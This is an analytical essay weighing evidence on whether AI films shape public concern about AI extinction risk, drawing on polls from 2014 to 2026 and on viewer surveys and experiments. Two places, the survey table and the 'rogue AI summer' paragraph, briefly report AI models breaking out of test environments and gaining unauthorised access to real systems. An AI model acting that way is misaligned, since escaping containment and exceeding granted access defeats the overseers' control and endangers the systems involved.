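Warnings about superintelligence first became front-page news in 2014, around the time several films about AI came out. The exact dates of the warnings and the film releases are known, so they can be put in order.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 April 2014 | *Transcendence* opens in the United States |
| 19 April 2014 | Stephen Hawking and three other scientists publish an article on superintelligent machines |
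| July 2014 | Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* comes out in Britain |
| Early August 2014 | Elon Musk recommends the book and calls AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk compares developing AI to "summoning the demon" |
| 2 December 2014 | Hawking tells the BBC that full AI could end the human race |
| 21 January 2015 | *Ex Machina* opens in Britain, and in the United States in April |
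| 1 May 2015 | *Avengers: Age of Ultron* opens in the United States |

*Ex Machina* and *Age of Ultron* can't have caused the warnings of 2014, because nobody outside the studios had seen them. The warnings didn't cause the films either, because Alex Garland shot *Ex Machina* in the summer of 2013 and Marvel announced the title of *Age of Ultron* that July, a year before Bostrom's book. Neural networks had made striking progress since 2012, which may have influenced both the film-makers and the scientists who gave warnings. Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general AI, in January 2014, too late to inspire either film.

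*Transcendence* is the one film that came first. It opened a day before the article Hawking wrote with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, so the article can't have been a response to alarm among audiences. The four began with the film's release, which they thought would tempt people to dismiss very intelligent machines as science fiction, and argued that this could be the worst mistake in history. The film gave them an occasion to publish, and perhaps gave an editor a reason to accept the piece. They evidently feared that films would make readers complacent, the reverse of the usual complaint about *The Terminator*.

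*Transcendence* is an unlikely source of mass concern because it took only about $23 million in American cinemas, against a budget of at least $100 million. Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s, so the film didn't prompt his book. Older films are harder to rule out as an influence. In a television interview in June 2014, before the book came out, Musk brought up *The Terminator* while explaining why he worried about AI.

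Given the order of events, new films could not have been the source of the 2014 warnings, but they could have been a source of public concern in 2015. Months of headlines had prepared the audience for *Ex Machina* by the time it opened. Weekly search data could show whether interest in superintelligence jumped again when each film opened, but yearly newspaper totals are too coarse for this because they combine coverage of the January 2015 warnings with coverage of the May 2015 blockbuster.

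### Awareness of AI extinction risk since 2022

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to make existential risks better known, has asked Americans five times since December 2022 to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts anyone who lists AI, robots or computers as aware of extinction risk from AI. The question doesn't mention AI, so it measures what comes to mind unprompted, which is somewhere between attention and concern. Answers can refer to any kind of AI, not only superintelligence.

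*34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Observatory's post on the August 2026 survey, gives awareness figures for the whole series of surveys, which rose from 7% to 12%, 15%, 24% and then 34%. Each survey used 300 people from Prolific, a website where people sign up to answer questionnaires for money. The table adds the monthly rate of change, the 95% margin of error for each change (assuming random samples of 300), and some of the films and AI events between surveys.

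| Interval | Change in points | Points per month | Margin of error | Films about AI | AI events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 to Apr 2023 | +5 | 1.25 | ±4.7 | *M3GAN* | ChatGPT's first months, GPT-4, an open letter asking for a pause |
| Apr 2023 to Apr 2024 | +3 | 0.25 | ±5.5 | *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, *The Creator* | Experts' joint statement on extinction risk, first global AI safety summit |
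| Apr 2024 to Dec 2025 | +9 | 0.45 | ±6.3 | *Atlas*, *The Final Reckoning*, *M3GAN 2.0* | Reasoning models, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Dec 2025 to Aug 2026 | +10 | 1.25 | ±7.2 | *Mercy*, *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* | AI agents break out of tests and into real systems |

The change from 12% to 15% could easily be chance. The last two changes are too large for that, and the first is borderline. The Observatory's post also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is now rising faster than before. The monthly rate of increase went up by 0.8 points between the last two intervals, but the margin of error on that difference is about 1.1 points, so the acceleration could be chance.

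Awareness grew most slowly in the year studios released *The Creator*, about a war between humans and AI, and *Dead Reckoning*, in which a rogue AI threatens the world. This counts against a large, immediate effect of films. It counts almost as much against the idea that expert warnings drive awareness, because hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI that same year. The early rise followed both ChatGPT and *M3GAN*, and their effects can't be separated using this series.

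The Observatory's post suggests that the latest rise was caused by faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" that the media covered heavily. PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These events are a more plausible cause than the year's films, neither of which was a great hit, but the post offers its explanation only as a personal impression.

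Five surveys are too few to support more than impressions. The regression above has four unknown numbers (a, b, c and d), and the surveys provide only four pairs of consecutive results, so it could fit them perfectly even if Films held unrelated data. Prolific's volunteers also spend more time online than most Americans and may hear AI news sooner. Otto, who wrote up the December 2025 survey for the Observatory, called the method rough. Some participants didn't take every question seriously, and some contradicted themselves.

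### A different question gives a different trend

The polling company YouGov asks people directly how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% in YouGov's survey that November, and MarketingProfs reports 36% for the end of 2024. Concern therefore fell by ten points in twenty months, even though films such as *The Creator* and *Dead Reckoning* came out during that time. Unprompted awareness did not fall over the same period and may have risen. Perhaps fewer people were worried, but those who still worried had the subject more firmly in mind.

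Concern then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in late June, according to YouGov. This is the best case for a film effect in the series, because *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, in which an AI tries to destroy humanity with nuclear weapons, opened in May. But the film's audience was probably too small to explain the rise. It took about $197 million in the United States and Canada, or roughly 17 million tickets, equal to about 6% of American adults. More than a third of viewers would have been concerned already. Even if every ticket went to a different American adult and the film alarmed every viewer who wasn't yet worried, concern would have risen by only about four points. Trailers and conversation reach more people than the film does, but probably with less force. The June survey had a margin of error of about four points, so part of the rise may also be chance.

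Concern about AI has since split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Both groups watch blockbusters, so films could explain this split only if they raised concern among liberals alone. Political news is a simpler explanation, since a Republican president had dismissed the risks of AI.

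### The surge of September 2026

In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described how public discussion of human extinction from AI had faded since 2023. Many people still thought it possible. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

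Public attention rose within days in September. On the 8th, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, saying the industry was gambling with people's lives. Millions of people had viewed his posts by the following day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who still worked on safety at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading companies to slow down together.

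The polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none, and that 26% thought AI leaders' warnings about this risk were a marketing stunt. On policy, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI and 31% wanted it to continue.

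The poll measures concern about extinction during a week of alarming news, but it can't show how much the news increased that concern, because Politico published no earlier result for the same question. Comparing it with other polls would be misleading. The 27% in June said extinction was *likely*, whereas the 63% includes everyone who saw a moderate risk. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, which is an easier statement to agree with. Public First also asked its question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that between 55% and 65% in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk, so the American result was not unusual.

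The surge in attention has a clearer cause than the level of concern does. The surge began with a resignation, in a week when no major film about AI opened. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asks why this warning spread when so many earlier ones had not. Familiarity with science fiction can't fully explain the surge, because Americans knew *The Terminator* just as well in March, when hardly anyone was talking about extinction.

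## Whether people who watch science fiction see AI differently

Several teams have asked people both what they watch and what they think of AI or robots. In most of these surveys, science fiction fans liked the machines more than other people did.

### Fans are friendlier to AI

The most informative of these surveys began in March 2020, when the National Opinion Research Center interviewed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults for Paul Brewer and colleagues. An early announcement, the University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020), reported that 67% of people who often watched science fiction wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch it. Fans were also more likely to think that AI would benefit society. Brewer found this fascinating because films so often portray AI negatively.

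Self-selection alone could produce such a gap. The gap was just as large between people who used voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, of whom 63% wanted to develop AI, and people who didn't, of whom 51% did. People who enjoy technology probably both buy these gadgets and watch science fiction films.

An older survey about robots, *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011), found a similar pattern. In 2010, 287 people took part. Of these, 132 were visitors to Secret Cinema in London, where ticket holders explore a warehouse of actors and sets before watching a film whose title they don't know in advance. They filled in the questionnaire before meeting a robot Riek had brought, which copied people's facial expressions. The other 155 answered online. Everyone marked which of 12 robot films they had seen and completed a standard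 questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots.

The more of the films people had seen, the less negative they were about robots (r = −.281, so the number of films accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes). Three films with sympathetic robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, also had small individual links with liking robots. *The Terminator*, *2001* and the other films with threatening robots had no significant link in either direction, which is weak evidence against the idea that menacing films put people off robots. But people who already like robots may be more likely to choose *Wall-E*, and Riek and colleagues acknowledge that fans were probably already interested in technology. The participants were also an unusual sample, because they were people who dress up for a mystery film.

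Brewer and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how much support for AI differed with each step up in science fiction viewing. They combined three questions (whether to develop AI, whether to fund AI research publicly and whether to ban AI) into a score from 0 for strong opposition to 4 for strong support. Viewing had four levels, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. The regression allowed for differences in age, gender, race, education, income, religion, politics, total television viewing, reliance on technology, trust in scientific authority, and how often people followed technology news and talked about new technology.

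With these controls, each step of viewing was associated with only .04 more support, which was not statistically significant. Near-daily viewers therefore scored about .12 higher than people who rarely watched. Support was more strongly associated with other traits. It was .27 higher for each step of deference to scientific authority and .11 higher for each step of following technology news, and women scored .21 lower than men. If fans are more often men who trust scientists and keep up with technology, those traits could explain most of the original gap of 12 percentage points.

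Statistical controls can also remove part of the effect being studied. Suppose *Ex Machina* makes somebody curious about AI, she starts reading technology news, and the news makes her more supportive. Researchers who control for news reading would attribute the change to the news, even though the film started it.

### The same people six months later

Between 21 September and 2 October 2020, 1,205 of the original respondents answered the questions about AI again. Their average support had hardly moved, from 2.57 to 2.66, but individuals had moved more than that. Brewer and colleagues could therefore test whether science fiction viewers had changed differently from other people. Their main regression, which used 1,017 of the respondents, was:

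Support in autumn = 1.35 + .48·(support in March) + .02·(viewing) + .10·(technology news) − .04·(talk) + other controls

Because the equation includes support in March, it compares people who started from the same score, so any difference between them in the autumn must have appeared since then. If one person watches science fiction nearly every day and another hardly ever does, but they match on everything else in the equation, it predicts a difference of just .06 (three steps of .02), which was not significant. For two people who differed only in how closely they followed technology news, the predicted difference was .30, which was significant but still modest on a five-point scale.

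The standard error for viewing was .03, so the true figure could plausibly be between about −.04 and .08 per step. Between the rarest and the most frequent viewers, that range runs from a fall of .12 to a rise of .24. Science fiction is therefore unlikely to have turned its regular viewers strongly against AI during those six months, though it may have had a small effect in either direction.

However, six months is a short time, and controlling for earlier attitudes removes the effects of films seen long ago along with self-selection. Someone who saw *The Terminator* as a teenager in 1984 and has distrusted machines ever since would already have had a low score in March 2020, which the regression would use as her starting point. The panel therefore provides little evidence about the slow process that cultivation theory describes. Most American cinemas were also closed for much of that spring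 and summer, so people were mainly watching television and older films, many of which they had probably seen before.

The March scores were also imperfect, because three questions can't fully measure a person's enthusiasm. An enthusiast who happened to score low in March would tend to score higher in the autumn even if her views hadn't changed. If fans are often enthusiasts, this would raise the viewing coefficient slightly and might hide a small negative effect. The result for technology news has a similar weakness, since people who follow it may have become more supportive for another reason, such as using more new technology during the pandemic.

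Brewer and colleagues measured viewing only in March, so they couldn't test whether people's attitudes to AI changed what they watched. They also measured support for AI in general, not concern about it or about superintelligence, so a viewer could have become more worried without their score changing.

### News and conversation

An average effect close to zero can hide larger effects that differ between people. To look for these, Brewer and colleagues added interaction terms, which multiply measures of two habits together. The link between watching science fiction and support became more positive the more closely people followed technology news (interaction coefficient .06) and more negative the more they talked about technology (−.09). Both interactions were significant.

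Each habit is scored from 0 (rarely) to 3 (nearly every day). Among people who had the same level of support in March, the predicted gap in autumn support between near-daily and rare viewers is 3 × (.02 + .06·news − .09·talk). The table gives this gap for four kinds of people.

| Follows technology news | Talks about technology | Predicted gap in support |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Rarely | +.06 |
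| Nearly every day | Rarely | +.60 |
| Rarely | Nearly every day | −.75 |
| Nearly every day | Nearly every day | −.21 |

Brewer and colleagues emphasise the larger gaps. Among people who regularly followed technology news, they report predicted scores of 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for non-viewers. Their formula reproduces that gap only for somebody who reads about technology almost every day and hardly ever talks about it, and there can't be many such people. For a person with the sample's average habits (1.60 for news and 1.15 for talk), the two interactions nearly cancel and the gap is about .04. Adding all the interaction terms, including one between news and talk, raised the share of variation the regression explained from 48.5% to 49.3%. Brewer and colleagues warn against overstating the interactions.

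The researchers explain the news result by suggesting that coverage helped fans interpret what they had watched. Of 114 stories about AI that major American news outlets ran during the months of the survey, 55% used the social progress frame and 33% the Pandora's box frame. Mostly favourable news may have made helpful machines such as Data seem plausible and murderous ones seem exaggerated. Conversation may have done the reverse, because a murderous machine makes a better story to tell a friend. Both ideas are reasonable, but the researchers didn't ask people which films they had watched or what they had said about them. If the idea about news is right, science fiction could have the opposite effect when the news is frightening, as it was in September 2026.

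### Support alongside worry

People who watch more science fiction can also be both more supportive of a technology and more worried about it. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,035 American adults in December 2022 about programs that generate images. Each step up in science fiction viewing went with .13 more support for AI art on a five-point scale, and with .07 more agreement that image generators would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. Viewers also held stronger opinions on both subjects. Respondents answered only once, so self-selection could explain all these results. Hollywood had hardly portrayed image generators by then, so viewers are unlikely to have taken these particular opinions from a film.

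Attitudes to technologies that nobody has built may be a closer guide to how people think about superintelligence. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about uploading human minds to computers and about terraforming, or making other planets habitable. After controlling for other traits, each step up in science fiction viewing was associated with .31 more support for mind uploading and .16 more for terraforming, again on five-point scales. People who watched a lot of science fiction liked the idea of mind uploading more than others did, even though the television series *Black Mirror* has shown a man keeping uploaded minds as imprisoned servants. They were not significantly more likely to think it would be achieved. Few people can have opinions about terraforming strong enough to determine what they watch, but a general enthusiasm for technology could easily explain both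 their viewing and their support.

Nader and colleagues tested whether people's views of AI depend on how realistic they think the films are. They began with focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, who watched clips from films including *Terminator 2*, *2001* and *Her* and discussed whether worry about an AI apocalypse was justified. The researchers used these discussions to write the questions for their 2020 survey. Respondents who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically were more likely to see AI as a possible emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as a threat to jobs or a tool of surveillance.

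People who trust the films may absorb their plots, or their existing views about AI may lead them to trust the films. Somebody who already thinks that AI could wipe out humanity will naturally find *The Terminator* more realistic than somebody who thinks the idea is absurd. The tests also compared only two answers at a time and did not adjust for differences in education or knowledge of computers. People who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to expect a takeover, so whether viewers believe a film seems to matter more than whether they have seen it.

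### What comes to mind, and whether people believe it

In their March interviews, Brewer and colleagues also asked people what first came to mind about AI. Two coders independently sorted the answers and could put an answer in more than one category. The last column shows how much each kind of answer raised or lowered support for AI, after controls.

| Kind of answer | Share of people | Most common examples | Link with support |
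|---|---|---|---|
| General science and technology | 48% | Robots (554 people), computers (245) | Not tested |
| Pandora's box | 13% | End of the world or takeover (56), surveillance (39), job loss (38) | −.26 |
| Science fiction | 11% | Terminator or Skynet (35), *I, Robot* (15), the film *A.I.* (12) | −.03, not significant |
| Specific products and uses | 9% | Alexa (45), Siri (30) | Not tested |
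| Social progress | 9% | Helpful (61), a positive future (31) | +.39 |

More people thought of Alexa than of the Terminator and Skynet combined. Only about 3% mentioned AI taking over or ending the world, the answers closest to concern about superintelligence. Just 1% gave an answer that counted as both science fiction and Pandora's box. So most people who thought of a film did not also express a fear, although many typed only a word or two and may have had more in mind. Films may also have influenced some of the 554 people who typed "robots", since few Americans owned a robot more advanced than a vacuum cleaner.

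People who watched more science fiction were more likely to name it, as one would expect. The coefficient in the paper's table is .28, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.3, so each step up the viewing scale raised the odds of naming science fiction by roughly a third. The paper also gives an odds ratio of 10.02, but this is a misprint. It would mean that each step multiplied the odds by ten, and that going from the bottom of the scale to the top multiplied them by a thousand. The 10.02 is probably the Wald statistic, a measure of how far a coefficient is from zero, which should be close to 10 here. Viewing did not significantly predict either Pandora's box or social progress answers, while following technology news predicted both.

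Far more people recognise the Terminator than think of it first when asked about AI. *AI and science fiction*, an online chapter from a master's thesis, quotes a 2019 survey by the Allensbach Institute for the German Informatics Society. When asked which machines with AI they knew from films, books or comics, 76% of Germans aged 16 and over named the Terminator. This shows only that the character is famous, although the thesis treats it as confirmation that the films have had a lasting effect on how the public sees AI. The other best-known AI in the survey was R2-D2, the loyal droid from *Star Wars*, but its fame is not evidence that Germans trust robots.

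Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a press release from the German digital industry association, reports on a survey from the following year in which 20% of 1,004 people aged 16 and over thought machines would take over the world at some point. About a quarter expected AI not to work and to fall short of the high hopes for it. If opinion did not change much between the two surveys, more than half of Germans knew the Terminator and didn't expect machines to take over, even if everyone who expected a takeover knew the character.

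### Knowing the story without seeing the film

Comparing viewers with non-viewers works best if the non-viewers know little about the films, but most of them know a good deal. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports interviews with 60 students in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25, none of them studying science or engineering. Only 15 said they liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up unprompted, including at least 35 of the other 45. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others knew the plots from friends or from jokes on the internet.

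The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what they really expected. The students easily imagined bad futures, such as machine dictatorships and wars between humans and robots, and about a third of them just named a film and assumed the interviewer would know what they meant. Their good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with better healthcare, smart homes and robots that washed the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap" and attribute it largely to a shortage of stories about good futures.

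Most of the students did not expect the films to come true. Six thought science fiction was entirely unrealistic and two thought it highly realistic. The typical view was that it exaggerates real problems. Many thought the worst scenarios would only be possible in 100 to 200 years. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films excessively negative. In these interviews, films influenced what students could picture more than what they thought likely. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film plot. Stephen Hawking and his co-authors feared the same thing when *Transcendence* opened in 2014.

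The interviews can't show that films caused the imagination gap. Disaster may be easier to describe than contentment regardless of films, and one student pointed out that a future where everyone is happy offers less drama. Sixty students from one city also don't represent the public. The two sets of interviews do suggest that films matter less once people can use AI themselves. Before ChatGPT, science fiction was often the students' main source of ideas about AI, but the later group relied more on their own experience with chatbots and talked more about misinformation and jobs. However, AI's rapid progress made the films seem more realistic to some of them.

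If these plots reach nearly everyone, surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers could miss most of the influence of films. If *The Terminator* had made every American more afraid of AI by the same small amount, through jokes and headlines as much as through the film itself, a survey would find no difference between the two groups. Non-viewers are also a minority. In a 2016 CBS News poll cited in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021), only 19% had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. The small coefficients in Brewer and colleagues' panel therefore measure the effect of watching more science fiction in a country where most people already know these plots.

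### Asking people whether films influenced them

*Shaping Machines in Our Image* (Negi, Negi and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey that asked 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India directly whether science fiction films had a significant impact on their views of AI. Two-thirds of the students were studying computer science or electronics. Overall, 67.5% agreed or strongly agreed, 27.2% were neutral and 5.3% disagreed. The abstract says that 67.5% acknowledge the films as "a primary influence", which is a much stronger claim. A student could agree that films had a significant impact and still have learned more from lectures, news or ChatGPT.

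The students' viewing habits are another reason for doubt. Twenty-one of them (13.9%) said they never watched science fiction films, but only eight students disagreed that such films had affected their views, so at least 13 who never watched them didn't disagree. They may have picked up the plots from other people, as some of the Hungarian students had, or they may not have thought hard about the question. Another 37.1% watched only one or two a year, so at least 18.5% of all the students watched two or fewer a year and still reported a significant impact.

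*A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023) reported an even higher figure, with 113 of 121 respondents saying that science fiction had influenced their views of AI at least a little. Four of the five possible answers counted as some degree of influence, and only 16 people chose the strongest. The researchers recruited on Reddit, including in forums for science fiction fans, and then among their own contacts, and 41 of the respondents had doctorates. Most respondents (58.7%) also expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives, so any influence science fiction had evidently didn't leave most of them pessimistic.

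Even with a perfect sample, the answers would be weak evidence. People can only guess whether films changed their view of AI, because they can't observe what they would think if they had never seen or heard of those films. Their guesses probably depend on how easily a film comes to mind and on whether it seems reasonable that films influence people. The question is leading, and many people tend to agree with whatever statement a researcher puts to them. It also doesn't separate fear from enthusiasm, since someone who wanted to become an engineer because of R2-D2 and someone who fears AI because of Skynet would both say yes.

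The same doubts apply when people say where they learned about AI. In July 2019, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries, and 40% said they had learned about it from films or television shows, compared with 45% for social media and 42% for television reports and commentary. This is good evidence that many people associate AI with entertainment, but it doesn't show what they concluded about AI from what they watched.

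People who say science fiction hasn't influenced them may be just as wrong. Eight of the 60 Hungarian students said that it had not affected how they thought about AI, but seven of those eight had brought up science fiction themselves during the interview.

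## Experiments with films, film images and reminders of films

The surveys can't show whether science fiction made its fans friendlier to AI or whether people who already liked technology chose to watch it. Experimenters rule out this self-selection by randomly assigning what each participant sees.

Most experiments show people something for a few seconds or minutes and question them immediately afterwards. They therefore measure the effect of one more exposure on people who have already had many. Suppose each film about killer machines permanently lowers a viewer's support for AI by .02 on a scale from 0 to 4. After twenty such films, the viewer's support would have fallen by .40. But if answers vary as much as they did in the American survey of March 2020, an experiment with one such film would need about 32,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting its effect. A film that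 lowered support by .40 for only one evening would produce a large effect in an experiment but have little influence on public opinion.

### Pictures of Skynet

The largest of these experiments was part of that March 2020 survey. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned each of the 1,936 American adults one of four texts and, separately, one of four sets of images. This made 16 groups of about 120 people.

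Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group read nothing more. A second also read that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the social progress frame). A third read that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity" (the Pandora's box frame). The fourth read both frames. Some participants saw no images. The others saw either an Amazon Echo Dot with the Siri logo, two friendly-looking personal robots, or the Skynet logo with a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. Everyone then answered the survey's three questions about support for AI, scored from 0 to 4.

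Images alone had no significant effect on support (p = .25), but the texts had a small effect. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the social progress text, 2.41 among those who read the Pandora's box text and 2.50 among those who read neither. The first two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that read no text, so even an explicit warning about the end of humanity did not clearly lower support. With roughly 500 people for each set of images, the experiment would probably have detected an effect of images as large as the difference in support between the two text groups.

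The effect of the images depended on the text beside them (p = .01). Support was lowest, at 2.22, when the film villains accompanied the Pandora's box text, and highest, at 2.70, when Siri and Alexa accompanied the social progress text. Part of this .48 gap may be due to chance, since with 16 groups of this size the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about .29 even if the texts and images had no effect. But chance is unlikely to have put the most threatening combination at the bottom and the most reassuring one at the top. Pictures of film villains probably strengthen a frightening text a little.

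Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people needed a text to know what to conclude from the pictures. A picture of a Terminator is ambiguous, since a Terminator is the hero of the second film. The images also affected men and women differently, but this was one result among many additional tests by gender, age, education, party and religion, and a few such differences will turn up by chance.

The randomly assigned pictures made no overall difference, but frequent science fiction viewers in the same survey were more supportive of AI than other people, the University of Delaware announced. Seeing a picture is a poor substitute for years of watching films, so the experiment doesn't prove that self-selection caused the whole gap. It also measured only support for AI in general, not concern about superintelligence.

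### The "killer robots" label

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, call them "killer robots". Critics accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to frighten the public. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who also interviewed campaigners for *Rethinking the political science fiction nexus*, tested this accusation in 2013 with a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. Half answered a question about "autonomous weapons", and half answered the same question about "killer robots".

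Carpenter reported on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed. She concluded that campaigners were channelling an existing fear. With 500 people in each half, though, the survey could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about six percentage points.

Kevin Young and Carpenter published a fuller experiment in 2018, which they summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit films and series on a list they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. The list of titles served as the reminder of the films, although their article refers to killer-robot "images". Neither this reminder nor the "killer robots" label significantly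 changed opinion in the sample as a whole.

People who had seen many science fiction films were more likely to oppose the weapons. This is only a correlation, because the number of films people had seen, unlike the order of the questions, was not randomly assigned. Self-selection could explain it, as it could explain why fans are friendlier to AI in general. The two correlations are compatible, because a person can love new technology and still not want a machine to decide whom to kill.

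Opposition among the heaviest viewers was stronger still when they answered the film questions first. Because the order of the questions was random, this is better evidence of causation, but it depends on a small part of the sample. If the heaviest viewers made up a tenth of the sample, about 50 of them would have answered the film questions first and about 50 afterwards, and opposition in the two groups would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The list of films may also have reminded these viewers that they were fans, not only of the plots.

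Young and Carpenter also let people explain their views in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical objections to letting machines kill. Young and Carpenter think public opposition comes mainly from legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. Autonomous weapons don't have to be more intelligent than people, so the experiment provides little evidence about public concern over superintelligence, even though Skynet is both a weapon and a superintelligence.

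### Whole films and episodes

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues used a much stronger treatment than a picture or a list of titles. They randomly assigned German university students to watch either *Robot & Frank* (2012), about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief and his service robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. Both films last almost an hour and a half, and the students found them equally absorbing. The researchers excluded six people who had already seen or heard of one of the films and three who missed the follow-up, leaving 56.

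Students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what robots might do for elderly people, by 1.00 point on a five-point scale, and the difference was still 0.97 about two weeks later. This shows that a film can have a lasting effect. The effect isn't very surprising, because one question asked whether students could name several chores that a robot could do for an elderly person, and the 89-minute film had just shown them a robot doing such chores.

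The film did not significantly change students' willingness to use such a robot. On average, those who watched it were .16 more willing immediately afterwards and .12 more willing two weeks later. With so few students, the true immediate effect could plausibly range from a fall of about .3 to a rise of about .7, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots felt that the robots fitted better with their own principles, and these students were more willing to use one. The researchers estimate that the film increased willingness by .30 through this chain, but they randomised only the film. The later links are correlations between questionnaire answers, and a student who already liked robots might well have answered favourably at every step.

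The researchers acknowledge that a film about human arrogance and dangerous technology might have produced more negative results. Willingness to use a service robot is also weak evidence of what someone thinks about superintelligence, because a person could welcome a robot that makes the beds and still think that a much more intelligent machine might kill everyone.

In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Mara and Appel had 75 people meet Telenoid, a humanlike robot, after reading a science fiction story about it, an information leaflet or nothing. OnFiction (2015), a blog on the psychology of fiction, reports that the people who had read the story found the robot less eerie and more appealing than the others did. In a 2021 thesis, Naneva showed people identical robots and varied whether they seemed real or fictional. People said they liked the robots more, and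 were more positive about robots in general, when they believed the robots were real, but a measure of their implicit attitudes showed no difference.

In *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Brandt showed American students clips from the "White Christmas" episode of *Black Mirror*. In the clips, a digital copy of a woman's mind learns that it is now the control system for her smart home, suffers weeks of sensory deprivation until it obeys, and then goes to work. Students watched the first part (about four and a half minutes), the first two parts, or all three (about 12 minutes). Those who saw all three felt more sympathy for the copy than those who saw only the first. But the groups did not differ in whether they thought humanity would be better off with sentient AI, or in how likely they thought such AI was to ever exist.

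Every group watched at least the first four and a half minutes, which could have changed everyone's view of AI equally. Brandt also dropped 67 of the original 169 participants because they had not finished the survey. If squeamish people gave up during the longer versions, their departure reintroduced self-selection, and the remaining groups were no longer comparable. The AI in the episode is the victim, so the sympathy Brandt measured is nearly the opposite of concern about what AI might do to people.

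Researchers seem not to have run the obvious experiment of randomly assigning several hundred people to watch either the whole of *The Terminator* or an equally exciting film without AI, then asking them immediately, and again months later, how likely AI is to cause human extinction. This would be expensive because it takes two hours of each participant's time, which may be why researchers have mostly used pictures, sentences and clips.

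### Dystopian films and political violence

The best evidence that film clips can change an opinion comes from research on topics other than AI. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments with 272 adults recruited online and about 700 college students. Some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which young people rebel against a brutal government, and watched scenes from the film. In one experiment, another group did the same with *Divergent*, a similar story. Control groups read and watched nothing before answering.

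Participants used a slider to rate how often various actions are justified against a government that people see as unjust, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The table combines the *Hunger Games* and control groups from all three experiments.

| Action | Control group | *Hunger Games* group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 | −1 |
| Damage to property | 28 | 34 | +6 |
| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 | +5 |
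| Violent protest | 21 | 27 | +6 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 | +7 |

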